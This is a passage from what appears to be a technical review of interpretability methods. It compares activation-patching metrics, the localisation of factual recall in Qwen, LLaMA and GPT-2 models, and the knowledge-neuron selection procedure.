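| Normalised logit difference | +0.33 | +1 | −0.33 |
| Fall in KL divergence | +1.52 | +3.18 | −1.57 |
| Is "Paris" the top answer? | No | Yes | No |

Log-probability and KL divergence show the harmful component clearly, but they aren't additive either. Under both metrics, three patches applied together have a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.

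Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs doesn't remove the distortion. For example, one helpful patch recovers 33% of the gap in logit difference but only 7% of the gap in probability. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* normalises probability effects this way for each fact to compare models whose gaps differ widely. The diffusion models had weaker and more diffuse peaks than the ordinary models. This could have been a side effect of the score, since localisation tends to be sharper for facts with a high clean probability. The study therefore repeated the comparison within groups of facts with similar clean probabilities, and the diffusion models still had the weaker peak in every group.

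### Which subject tokens matter

Meng and colleagues scored their interventions by probability when they found evidence that GPT-2 XL recalls facts at the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda tested how much this finding depended on the metric. In the same model, they restored MLP outputs at every token position, five layers at a time. They then summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided that sum by the total for the middle subject tokens.

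| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noising | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token clearly matters most when the score is probability. Its lead is small under replacement when the score is logit difference, and the middle tokens have the larger total effect under noising. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency with other window sizes and in GPT-J. Li and Janson had weakened the special status of the last subject token by changing the corruption method, but these results show that changing the score alone can also weaken it.

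The shape of the probability curve could produce a gap like this. In the three-token example, a patch that adds 4 to the logit of "Paris" raises its probability by 0.324, six times as much as a patch that adds 2. If the last subject token had twice the logit effect of the middle tokens, scoring by probability could make it look six times as important. Zhang and Nanda don't test how much of the gap this explains.

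Whether logit difference is a better metric than probability depends on the research question. If the other logits stay the same, logit difference scores raising the probability of "Paris" from 0.00001 to 0.0001 the same as raising it from 0.10 to 0.53, though only the second change would much affect what the model outputs. The two changes should count equally if a researcher wants to know which components push the model towards the answer, but this is less obvious if the aim is to find what makes the model actually output "Paris".

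The probability curve can also inflate the effect of restoring a window of layers, as it did with the three patches. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a window had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring each of its layers separately. The curve explains only part of this gap, because the gap typically appears with logit difference too.

Using an additive score such as logit difference doesn't guarantee that the effects of a model's separate components add up. Kadu and colleagues use logit difference throughout, and they still had to test pairs of heads jointly. They found a small change for a pair of heads in GPT-2 small, and it held up on 24 new prompts from eight templates.

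### Finding harmful components

Some components make the right answer less likely. In the task where GPT-2 small completes a sentence about John and Mary, earlier research had found two "negative name mover" heads, 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) and 11.10 (layer 11, head 10), that noticeably hurt performance.

Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", logit difference and KL divergence detected the two harmful heads, 10.7 and 11.10. Probability detected 10.7 but missed 11.10. The average effect on probability was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so a harmful head needed a score of −0.027 or lower, and 11.10 scored −0.022.

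The original answer had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could score below −0.03. A harmful head had to remove nearly all of that probability to be detected. With noise corruption, the original answer kept a probability of 0.13, and both heads were detectable by probability.

Corrupting the prompt more thoroughly makes probability even less useful for finding components that work against the answer. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. They could then detect neither harmful head using probability, but they still could using logit difference.

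KL divergence isn't a dependable substitute for logit difference. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found both harmful heads using logit difference under either corruption method, but found none using probability or KL divergence.

Logit difference can also miss harmful heads when it is the target of an automated search. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm that searches for a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a task. The algorithm works backwards from the output and removes each connection that contributes too little to the chosen score. With logit difference as the target, it didn't recover the harmful heads in the John and Mary task. This is compatible with the patching results, because patching can measure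 how much a head lowers the logit difference, while the algorithm removes connections that don't raise it enough. With KL divergence, the algorithm recovered the harmful heads only when the threshold for removing a connection was very low.

### The case for logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda argue mainly that logit difference fits the way a transformer computes. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and the logit difference is a nearly linear function of the final stream (not exactly linear, because the model rescales the stream before computing the logits). A component can easily add 1 to the logit difference whatever the others do, but it can't easily add 0.20 to a probability, because the logit change needed depends on everything else in the stream.

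Logit difference also lets researchers exclude effects they aren't studying. Zhang and Nanda give the example of a head that raises the logits of all names. This head helps the model say "Mary" but doesn't help it choose Mary over John, so its effect cancels out of the difference.

Logits are also more practical, because probabilities are often too small to work with. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgements, "Acceptable" had a probability below 0.1 in 59% of examples. Shifts in probability were negligible, but shifts in the logits were still informative.

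Measuring the relative change in probability creates a different problem, because dividing by a very small probability magnifies every difference between layers. Zhang and Nanda tried a score devised by Stolfo and colleagues on arithmetic in GPT-J. It includes the gain in the right answer's probability divided by its probability in the corrupted run. Token replacement made that denominator tiny, which accounted for much of the score's extremely sharp peak.

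By November 2026, normalised logit-difference recovery was common enough for *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) to call it standard. Research on factual recall has been slower to adopt it, perhaps because many of these studies closely follow the original method. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* scores by probability, and so does *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026), which traces facts in a model that handles both speech and text.

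### What logit difference misses

The cancellation that makes logit difference useful can also hide part of factual recall. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) finds that models answer factual prompts by adding up several contributions, none of which works as well alone as the total. Some attention heads attend mainly to the relation, such as "plays the sport of", and raise the logits of many sports at once. MLP layers do some of this too. These contributions largely cancel in the logit difference between "basketball" and "baseball", even though they are why the model answers with a sport at all. Logit difference is therefore suitable for studying how the model picks the right sport, but it misses part of how the model recalls the fact.

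The result therefore depends on which wrong answer is used. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* takes its wrong answers from the CounterFact dataset, which pairs "Virginia" with "Milan" for the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". A component that raises the scores of all American states equally would get credit in this comparison, but none if the wrong answer were "Ohio". The study acknowledges that it defines its outcome against a single wrong answer.

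The logit difference can also rise solely because the wrong answer's logit falls. In the three-token example, a patch that lowers the logit of "Rome" by 2 gets the same score as one that raises the logit of "Paris" by 2. But lowering "Rome" raises the probability of "Paris" only to 0.016 and makes the third token the model's most likely answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can give high scores to patches that break the model. After token replacement, the corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so any damage that flattens the output lowers the probability of "Rome" and raises the score. In the example, a patch that made all logits equal would move the logit difference from −4 to 0, which would count as 67% recovery. When researchers use each pair of prompts in both directions, as Zhang and Nanda did for facts, a patch that removes any preference between the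 two answers scores exactly one half on average. A normalised score of 0.5 can therefore mean either that a component restored half of the preference for "Paris" or that the patch left the model with no preference between the answers.

One way to tell these apart is to report the two logits separately. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing* does this for one expert (a sub-network that handles only some tokens) in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Restoring the expert's contribution raised the logit difference by 0.463 on average, of which 0.394 came from a higher logit for the right answer and 0.069 from a lower one for the wrong answer. Separate logits can mislead, because raising every logit equally doesn't change the model's output. However, the right answer's probability and rank also improved in about two-thirds of cases, so an equal rise in all logits can't fully explain the result.

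Other studies avoid relying on a single wrong answer:

- *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the logit of the original confidence level with the average over the nine alternatives.
- *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the change in the right answer's logit relative to the average change over all four options, and separately checks whether the right answer comes out on top.
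- *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the average logit of a set of words for living things with that of a set for non-living things. It tried a version based on probabilities and rejected it because the values were compressed into a narrow range.
- *Rule vs.Consequence* adds up the probabilities of four ways of saying yes and four ways of saying no, then takes the difference of the logarithms.

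The last two methods weight the words in the set differently. An average of logits counts every word equally, including words the model would never produce in that context, while the logarithm of a summed probability depends mainly on the most likely word.

Logit difference requires a wrong answer to compare with the right one, and sometimes there is no usable one. If a researcher replaces the Eiffel Tower with the Louvre, the answer to both prompts is "Paris", and the logit difference is zero whatever the patch does. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) points out that the logit of the right answer alone still works here. Gaussian noising also provides no natural wrong answer, so Zhang and Nanda used the one from the matching replacement prompt.

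Probabilities can still saturate when they are computed over only two tokens. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) computes probabilities over only "True" and "False" and reports the difference between them. This difference equals tanh(LD/2), where LD is the logit difference between the two tokens. A component that adds 2 to LD therefore raises the reported difference by 0.76 if LD starts at 0, but by only 0.03 if LD starts at 4.

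### When KL divergence or accuracy fits better

KL divergence is well suited to measuring whether part of a model reproduces the full model's predictions. It needs no list of right and wrong answers, so it works for any next-token prediction. It also counts every departure from the full model's predictions as an error. By logit difference, a circuit can score higher than the model it is meant to explain if it leaves out heads that lower the score.

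Conmy and colleagues found that maximising logit difference gave unstable results on the John and Mary task. The established circuit has a logit difference of 3.55, but in one run of an early version of their algorithm, the value went as low as 1.5 and as high as 5.0. Trying to match the model's value was unstable too, because whether the algorithm kept a component depended on whether the current value was too high or too low. They concluded that KL divergence was the least flawed score they had tried, although a score designed for the task did better on completing Python documentation.

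KL divergence covers all tokens, which is a disadvantage when the claim is about one fact. On Zhang and Nanda's facts, GPT-2 XL gave about half of the probability to tokens other than the right answer. A component can therefore lower the divergence by restoring the balance between "the" and "a", even if it doesn't help the model choose Paris over Kyoto.

Accuracy is suitable for testing whether the model gets the answer right, for example in a final check that a proposed circuit can do the task. It works poorly for finding components, because many of them usually contribute and few can change the top answer alone. Restoring the Qwen3 expert, for example, had a clear effect on the logit difference but never made the right answer the model's first choice, so it had no effect on top-1 accuracy. All of these scores also cover only the next token or a short list of tokens. Longer answers need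 string matching or a measure of semantic similarity, and those can disagree as well.

### Reporting several scores

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing many scores and looking at all of them, since the extra scores take little compute compared with running the model. They suggest a table with a row for each patching experiment and a column for each score, including at least one score that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits. They count agreement between scores as stronger evidence than any single score, and they trust logit difference most when the scores disagree.

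Sometimes the choice of metric hardly affects the results. *Weight Patching* (2026), which studies how models follow instructions, compared KL divergence with a score based on the similarity of internal activations and found nearly the same attention heads and neurons with both. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments on Python documentation, two heads stood out under every combination of corruption method and score, while the other heads identified varied. Earlier work had already found that those two heads move the answer into place.

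Agreement between scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the scores come from the same runs and a misleading intervention can distort every one of them. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this on pairs of equal-sized circuits that automated methods had found for four tasks in pretrained language models. The worse circuit in each pair was the one that matched the full model's answers less often on new prompts or, for one task, gave fewer correct completions. When the rest of the model was replaced with activations from other prompts, KL divergence ranked the worse circuit higher in 18.0% of pairs, logit difference in 16.4% and probability difference in 17.6%.

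Across three ways of replacing the rest of the model, the worse circuit did better on all three scores in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or about 8%. Most of these errors were small, and the gap between the circuits reached five percentage points in only 144. The test compares the scores with a kind of accuracy, so some disagreement is inevitable when two circuits are close. Still, reporting all three scores would not have revealed any of these errors. Finding them takes a different intervention or a test of behaviour on new prompts.

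## Factual recall in Qwen models: restoring, severing and blocking components give different answers

Research on GPT-2 XL attributed factual recall mainly to MLP layers. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe and colleagues used three interventions to test whether this holds for other model families. In Qwen models, restoring activations and blocking outputs both implicated early attention layers, while severing layers implicated MLPs.

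The researchers studied 17 models: four sizes of GPT-2, GPT-J, three LLaMA models, five Qwen2.5 models and four DeepSeek models. Each DeepSeek model is a Qwen or LLaMA model that DeepSeek trained further on text from its larger R1 model. Three of the four are Qwen models, so eight of the 17 share the Qwen design. The researchers sampled 100 CounterFact prompts that the models answered correctly, and looked at the last subject token.

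### The three interventions

Choe and colleagues restored components using causal tracing as in the original study, adding noise to the subject and using probability as the score. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP layers had large effects. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model built on it, early attention layers stood out.

In the severing test, Meng and colleagues restored a clean activation but froze the MLP or attention outputs at their corrupted values. Choe and colleagues began with layers 0 to 15, which are a third of the layers in GPT-2 XL but all of the layers in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In the Qwen-based models, severing early attention had little effect, although restoring it had seemed effective.

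To make any contribution from attention easier to detect, they then severed the layers where its effect was most concentrated. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every layer has the same effect and close to 1 when a single layer has all of it. A high value doesn't imply a large effect, since a module could have a tiny effect in one layer and none elsewhere. In the Qwen-based models, the effect of attention was highly concentrated in the fourth layer. The table shows how much severing the selected layers reduced the restoration effect.

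| Model | MLP severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |

In the severing results, MLPs matter more than attention in every row. Qwen-2.5-1.5B looks much like LLaMA-3.2-1B, while GPT-2 XL differs from both, with attention accounting for nearly a third of the effect. These results alone give no reason to treat Qwen as a special case.

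Blocking, or knockout, starts from the undamaged prompt. Choe and colleagues set the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in a window of five consecutive layers, and moved the window through the model. They then counted how many of the model's 50 highest-ranked tokens were related to the subject. Blocking early MLP layers reduced this count sharply in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In the two Qwen-based models, blocking early attention layers also reduced it sharply.

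Choe and colleagues concluded that blocking is the more reliable test because severing had failed to suppress attention, leaving other routes for information to pass through it. They may be right about the other routes. But the two tests differ in much more than how thoroughly they suppress a module, so their different results don't show which is more reliable.

| Setting | Restoring | Severing | Blocking |
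|---|---|---|---|
| Starting run | Corrupted | Corrupted, with a clean activation restored | Clean |
| New value of the module's output | Clean | Corrupted | Zero |
| Layers | One at a time | Those with the most concentrated effect | Five in a row |
| Score | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the right answer | Share of top 50 tokens related to the subject |

### Sufficiency and necessity

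Restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient and removing it tests whether it is necessary, so how far the two tests agree depends on how components combine. Suppose the answer depends on an attention layer A and an MLP layer M, and the score is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't.

| How A and M combine | Gain from restoring A alone | Loss from removing A alone |
|---|---|---|
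| AND: the model needs both | 0 | 1 |
| OR: either is enough | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER: each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves the general version, which is that ADDER gates are the only ones that both tests fully recover.

Real models chain such gates together, and a short chain can produce all the Qwen results. For example, either of two early attention layers, A1 and A2, might carry "Eiffel" to the position of "Tower", where a later MLP layer, M, turns "Eiffel Tower" into "Paris". Restoring A1 in a corrupted run brings the answer back because M then receives the input for this step. Removing A1 alone has no effect because A2 also carries "Eiffel". Removing M destroys the answer, and so does removing a block of attention layers that includes both A1 and A2. This circuit stores the fact in M's weights, even though two of the three interventions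 point to attention.

Nobody has shown that Qwen has this circuit. If it does, and A2 masks A1, severing five attention layers together should reduce the effect much more than severing only the layer where the effect is most concentrated.

Severing may also understate the role of attention when the researcher restores only one subject token. If only "Tower" is restored, "Eiffel" is still noisy, so attention at "Tower" can get little useful information from it, and replacing attention's output with the corrupted version changes little. An MLP layer reads only its own position, which is clean, so severing it has a much larger effect. Restoring all the subject tokens before severing would correct this bias, but using a wider window wouldn't.

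Both explanations assume that early attention assembles the pieces of a name. To check this, Choe and colleagues built 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens. Restoring early attention still had a strong effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek counterpart, so assembling names can't be the whole explanation. The effect at the token after the subject also grew in all the models. They interpret this as the model using that token to start looking up the object when the subject is so short.

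### Backup components

When one component can compensate for the loss of another, removing either one alone has little effect, so both look unimportant. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested this by replacing the outputs of single attention heads with values from other text. In several models, later components made up for part of the loss, both on general text and on facts, though the amount varied between heads. If a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference and later components make up 0.7 when it is removed, an ablation experiment measures a contribution of only 0.3.

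In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) provide direct evidence of redundancy in factual recall. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each prompt, they searched for a small set of layers that could process the subject by themselves and still lead to the right answer, while the layers in between received activations from a prompt about a different subject. These sets averaged 5.91 layers in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a layer.

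Hochman and colleagues then let the search continue into deeper layers and found a different working path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. Alternative paths are about equally common in the two models, so redundancy is a poor explanation for any difference between the families. Redundancy is, however, a good reason to distrust a small effect from severing one layer in either model. The researchers caution that the models may not use the deeper paths in a normal run. They also treated each layer as a unit, so the paths don't show how much attention contributes.

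The word "backup" suggests a component that is idle until another one fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent repair comes from components that were active all along. They had four models, including Qwen2.5-7B, judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the core neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value to the value it has on the opposite statement, and measured how other components' contributions changed:

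contribution = baseline + slope × strength of the core signal

Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope opposes the core in normal operation, but less so as the core signal weakens, so removing the core also reduces this opposition. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well, which is hard to reconcile with components that switch on only after some threshold.

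Under either account, ablation makes the core look less important than it is, but only a true backup would mean that the model can get the same information from a second place. Ahmad and colleagues tested a single task and chose components whose weights linked them to words such as "true" and "false", so their account may not apply to recalling an object like "Paris".

### Why zero is a strange value

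Choe and colleagues blocked modules by setting their outputs to zero, which can remove more than the fact. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average that is the same for every input and a part that varies. Zeroing removes both, and if later layers rely on the average, they may fail for reasons unrelated to the fact about the Eiffel Tower.

Zero may not even be a neutral value for the information a researcher wants to delete. Suppose, in the setting of Ahmad and colleagues, that a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart. The neutral value is the midpoint, 4. Zero is on the "false" side, four times as far from the midpoint as 3 is. Zeroing the neuron on a true statement therefore gives the model an exaggerated signal that the statement is false, and zeroing it on a false statement strengthens the signal the researcher meant to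 remove.

The choice between zeros and average values sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads important for arithmetic word problems from Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with average values, a gap well within the variation between samples. However, removing five heads is a much smaller intervention than removing five entire attention layers, even if the layers are removed at only one position.

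The fixed five-layer window also complicates comparisons between families, because it covers 10% of the layers in GPT-2 XL, 18% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 31% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Repeating the knockout with average values, and with windows covering the same share of each model's layers, would show how much of the contrast comes from these choices.

### Counting related words instead of right answers

The knockout score comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They measured how much information about a subject GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had gathered at the subject's last token. They applied the model's final projection to the activations there, took the 50 highest-ranked tokens, and counted those that also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, excluding common words. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 XL's high-ranking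 tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".

Choe and colleagues kept the 50 tokens and the Wikipedia candidates but dropped the requirement of an exact match. A second model, Sentence-BERT, turns each token and each candidate into a vector, and a token counts if its cosine similarity to at least one candidate is 0.7 or more:

objects rate = 100 × (number of the 50 tokens with a similar enough candidate) / 50

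They made this change because a capable model may express the right idea in different words, which exact matching would miss. Their example similarity scores show how rough the cut-off is. "Movie" and "cinema" score 0.68 and fail, while "computer" and "laptop" score 0.71 and pass. Such a measure is hard to apply to facts because an embedding model could easily rate two capital cities as similar, so "Rome" might count as a match for "Paris". Each token also has more chances to match something when a subject has a long list of candidates.

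With either kind of matching, the rate doesn't measure whether the model answers correctly. If blocking a layer removed only "Paris" from the list, the rate would fall by 2 percentage points, but it would fall by 40 if "Paris" stayed in first place and 20 other related words, such as "France", "iron" and "tower", were replaced. Geva and colleagues used the rate to study how a model builds up a description of the subject, which it suits, but it is weaker evidence about where a model recalls a particular fact.

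The large drop in Qwen also doesn't show whether early attention stores information or moves it. Blocking early attention at "Tower" keeps that position from receiving the information that the previous word was "Eiffel", so the words related to the Eiffel Tower should disappear even if every fact about it is in the MLP layers. Scoring the knockout by the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" would at least make it comparable with the other two tests, and running it on the single-token subjects would remove most of the need to move information.

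### Does architecture determine where recall happens?

Choe and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture can lead to fundamentally different recall mechanisms. Their own results include several exceptions within families:

- Restoring early attention had a significant effect in GPT-2 Large, unlike in most of the GPT family.
- In LLaMA-3.2-3B, restoring attention at the last subject token had no clear effect, but blocking early attention caused a clear drop.
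- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave inconsistent results when they blocked its layers.
- In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, blocking either early attention or early MLP layers reduced the score.

The paper also compares the models' designs but finds no feature that explains the difference. LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B have MLP layers of similar width (14,336 and 13,824 neurons), yet the paper assigns recall to MLPs in LLaMA and to attention in Qwen. The total number of attention heads doesn't separate GPT-2 XL from Qwen, since GPT-2 XL has 1,200, between the 336 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the 1,920 of Qwen-2.5-14B. Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their computation, doesn't separate LLaMA from Qwen because both use it. Vocabulary size doesn't explain the pattern either. Model families also differ in training data and methods, so the paper allows that the difference between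 Qwen and LLaMA may not be architectural.

The sample is small for such comparisons. If the effect of restoring a layer varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 100 prompts would have a margin of error of about ±0.04. That would be precise enough to find a large peak, but not to rank two layers with similar effects. The models may also have been tested on different facts, since a prompt qualifies only if the model answers it correctly.

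The early attention site also appeared in a larger sample. In *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) restored activations in Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts and measured the effects by both probability and logit difference. Attention had its strongest effects in roughly layers 1 to 5, and MLPs had strong effects in the middle layers. They based the weights in their editing method on the logit differences summed over all layers, which gave attention 30% and MLPs 70% for this model. For Mistral-7B, attention got 10%. Attention can therefore peak sharply in early layers even when MLPs have the larger total effect.

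The site may not be unique to Qwen. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the score. They corrupted the subject with noise and scored the output by KL divergence. Every language model they tested, including LLaMA models and Qwen2.5-7B, had an early site in both MLP and attention layers at the subject tokens, and a later one at the end of the prompt. Their method makes these sites easier to find because it takes absolute values, so a component that hurts the answer counts as much as one that helps, and because it covers all the subject tokens instead of only the last. Even so, the result fits a difference of degree between the model families better than it fits two separate mechanisms.

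Severing still gives MLPs a larger role than attention. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B and found the largest gap between severing MLPs and severing attention in layers 3 to 10.

The location can also shift without any change in architecture. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, restored the residual stream at the last subject token in the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. The layer with the largest effect stayed at 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and moved from 11 to 12 in OLMo2-7B, but in Qwen3-8B it moved from 8 to 14. However, the Qwen3 effects are high over a wide range of layers, and layers 8 and 14 are both among the top six in each version. The averages also rest on few prompts. Kwon and colleagues started with 100 and kept those where noise lowered the probability of the right answer by more than 0.01, which left 48 for the base version and 41 for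 the instruction-tuned one. Tracing both versions on the same facts would show whether instruction tuning or the selection of prompts moved the peak.

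## Knowledge neurons: the effect of thresholds and prompt wording

Causal tracing and the later tests on Qwen models assigned facts to layers, while a parallel line of research looks for individual neurons. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed that a model expresses each fact through a few MLP neurons, called knowledge neurons, and found about four per fact. However, a threshold in their procedure largely determines that number, and later work found that the neurons identified for a fact often change when the question is reworded.

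### Finding the neurons behind an answer

Dai and colleagues studied BERT-base, a 2018 model with 12 layers and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, or 36,864 in total. BERT fills in a missing word using the context on both sides, so their prompts were sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They examined neurons only at the position of the blank.

They wanted to know how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the right answer. One option is the gradient, which is how fast that probability changes as the neuron's activation increases. But because probabilities saturate near 1, the gradient can be close to zero even for a neuron that the answer depends on. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by adding up gradients along a path from zero to the neuron's normal activation:

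attribution = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα ≈ (a / 20) × [P′(a/20) + P′(2a/20) + … + P′(a)]

Here, a is the neuron's normal activation, P(x) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has activation x, and P′ is the slope of P. The exact integral equals P(a) − P(0), the probability lost by setting the neuron to zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.50 normally and 0.30 with the neuron at zero, the attribution is 0.20.

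The experiments probably computed something slightly different. Changing each of the 36,864 neurons separately, in 20 steps and on nine prompts, would take 6.6 million gradient calculations, but the paper reports an average of 13.3 seconds per fact. Dai and colleagues almost certainly scaled all the neurons in a layer together and computed their gradients in one pass, as is usual with integrated gradients. A layer's scores then add up to the effect of zeroing the whole layer at that position, but one neuron's score can differ from the effect of zeroing it alone.

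A neuron can also score highly because it responds to the grammar of a prompt or to a particular word. To remove such neurons, Dai and colleagues used several wordings of each fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them. Their prompts came from ParaRel, a dataset of facts with expert-written templates. They used 27,738 facts from 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 templates per relation.

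Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.35 or rise to about 0.66. When Dai and colleagues selected neurons by their activation instead of their attribution, suppressing them lowered the probability by only 1.47%, and amplifying them also lowered it, by 1.27%.

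The suppression test is weaker evidence than the amplification test, because the attribution score already measures what happens between zero and the normal activation, while amplification moves the neurons outside that range. A test on sentences from the web is better still. The knowledge neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the object (with the object masked), compared with 0.019 on sentences that contained only the subject. For the fact about Dublin, the highest activations came from sentences that call it Ireland's capital, and the lowest from sentences that mention Dublin and Ireland without stating that fact.

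Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 of their roughly four knowledge neurons, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Some of the neurons therefore seem to correspond to a relation such as "capital of" rather than to a single fact. Most of the knowledge neurons were in BERT's top layers, whereas Meng and colleagues later located recall in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Dai and colleagues looked only at the position where the model predicts the answer, while Meng and colleagues found their middle-layer site at the position of the subject.

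### A rule that fixes the number of neurons

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same procedure to facts and to grammar. They state the selection rule as follows:

1. For each prompt, keep the neurons whose attribution is at least 20% of the highest attribution on that prompt.
2. Keep the neurons that pass this test on at least 70% of the prompts.
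3. If fewer than two or more than five neurons remain, lower or raise the 70% in steps of 5 percentage points until two to five remain.

At least one neuron always passes the first step, however small its effect, because the cut-off is relative to the strongest neuron. The third step then largely determines how many neurons the procedure reports. The next table shows this for three invented facts with 20 prompts each. It gives the number of neurons that pass at each required share of prompts.

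| Fact | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 14 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 88 | 74 | 61 | 50 | 38 | 27 | 16 | 9 | 4 |

If a neuron must pass the test on 70% of a fact's prompts, fact A has no knowledge neurons, fact B has four and fact C has 38. The rule lowers the requirement to 50% for A, keeps it at 70% for B and raises it to 90% for C. The procedure then reports three neurons for A and four each for B and C, so the three facts look about equally localised. But A's neurons may fail the test on half of the prompts, while C has dozens of neurons that pass on most of them.

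Dai and colleagues adjusted the share once per relation, until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. Their average of 4.13 is therefore partly a product of the rule. (They used the same target for the comparison neurons, of which there were 3.96 per fact.)

Niu and colleagues also report the counts before any adjustment for 34 ParaRel relations in three models. The table below groups the relations by their average count at 70%.

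| Model | Lowest and highest average | Fewer than 2 | 2 to 5 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.17 and 29.0 | 5 relations | 14 relations | 15 relations |
| GPT-2 small | 1.5 and 42.1 | 2 relations | 2 relations | 30 relations |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.04 and 18.1 | 21 relations | 8 relations | 5 relations |

Only 24 of the 102 averages were already in the target range. In GPT-2, most relations had too many neurons, and in LLaMA-2 most had too few. For one relation in LLaMA-2, the required share had to fall to an average of 36%. (The published counts for BERT and GPT-2 are in the order a computer gives when it sorts numbers as text, with 16.992 before 2.008, and the relation codes are also in alphabetical order. Some counts may therefore be next to the wrong relation, but this would not affect the totals here.)

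The suppression results are still meaningful, because the rule fixes how many neurons the procedure selects, not what happens when a researcher changes them. But a count of two to five can't be evidence that facts are stored in two to five neurons. One could instead test how many neurons it takes to change the answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) did this for two-step questions, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons per question and replaced their activations with values from the first step alone, which often made the model rank "Simba" above "Scar". With only 12 neurons, Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets.

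The smallest subset that changed the preference had one to six neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, one to eight in Llama-3.2-1B, and one to seven in Gemma-3-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so. Researchers can therefore measure how many neurons a change requires, but there may be no single set of neurons to find.

### Neurons for grammatical number

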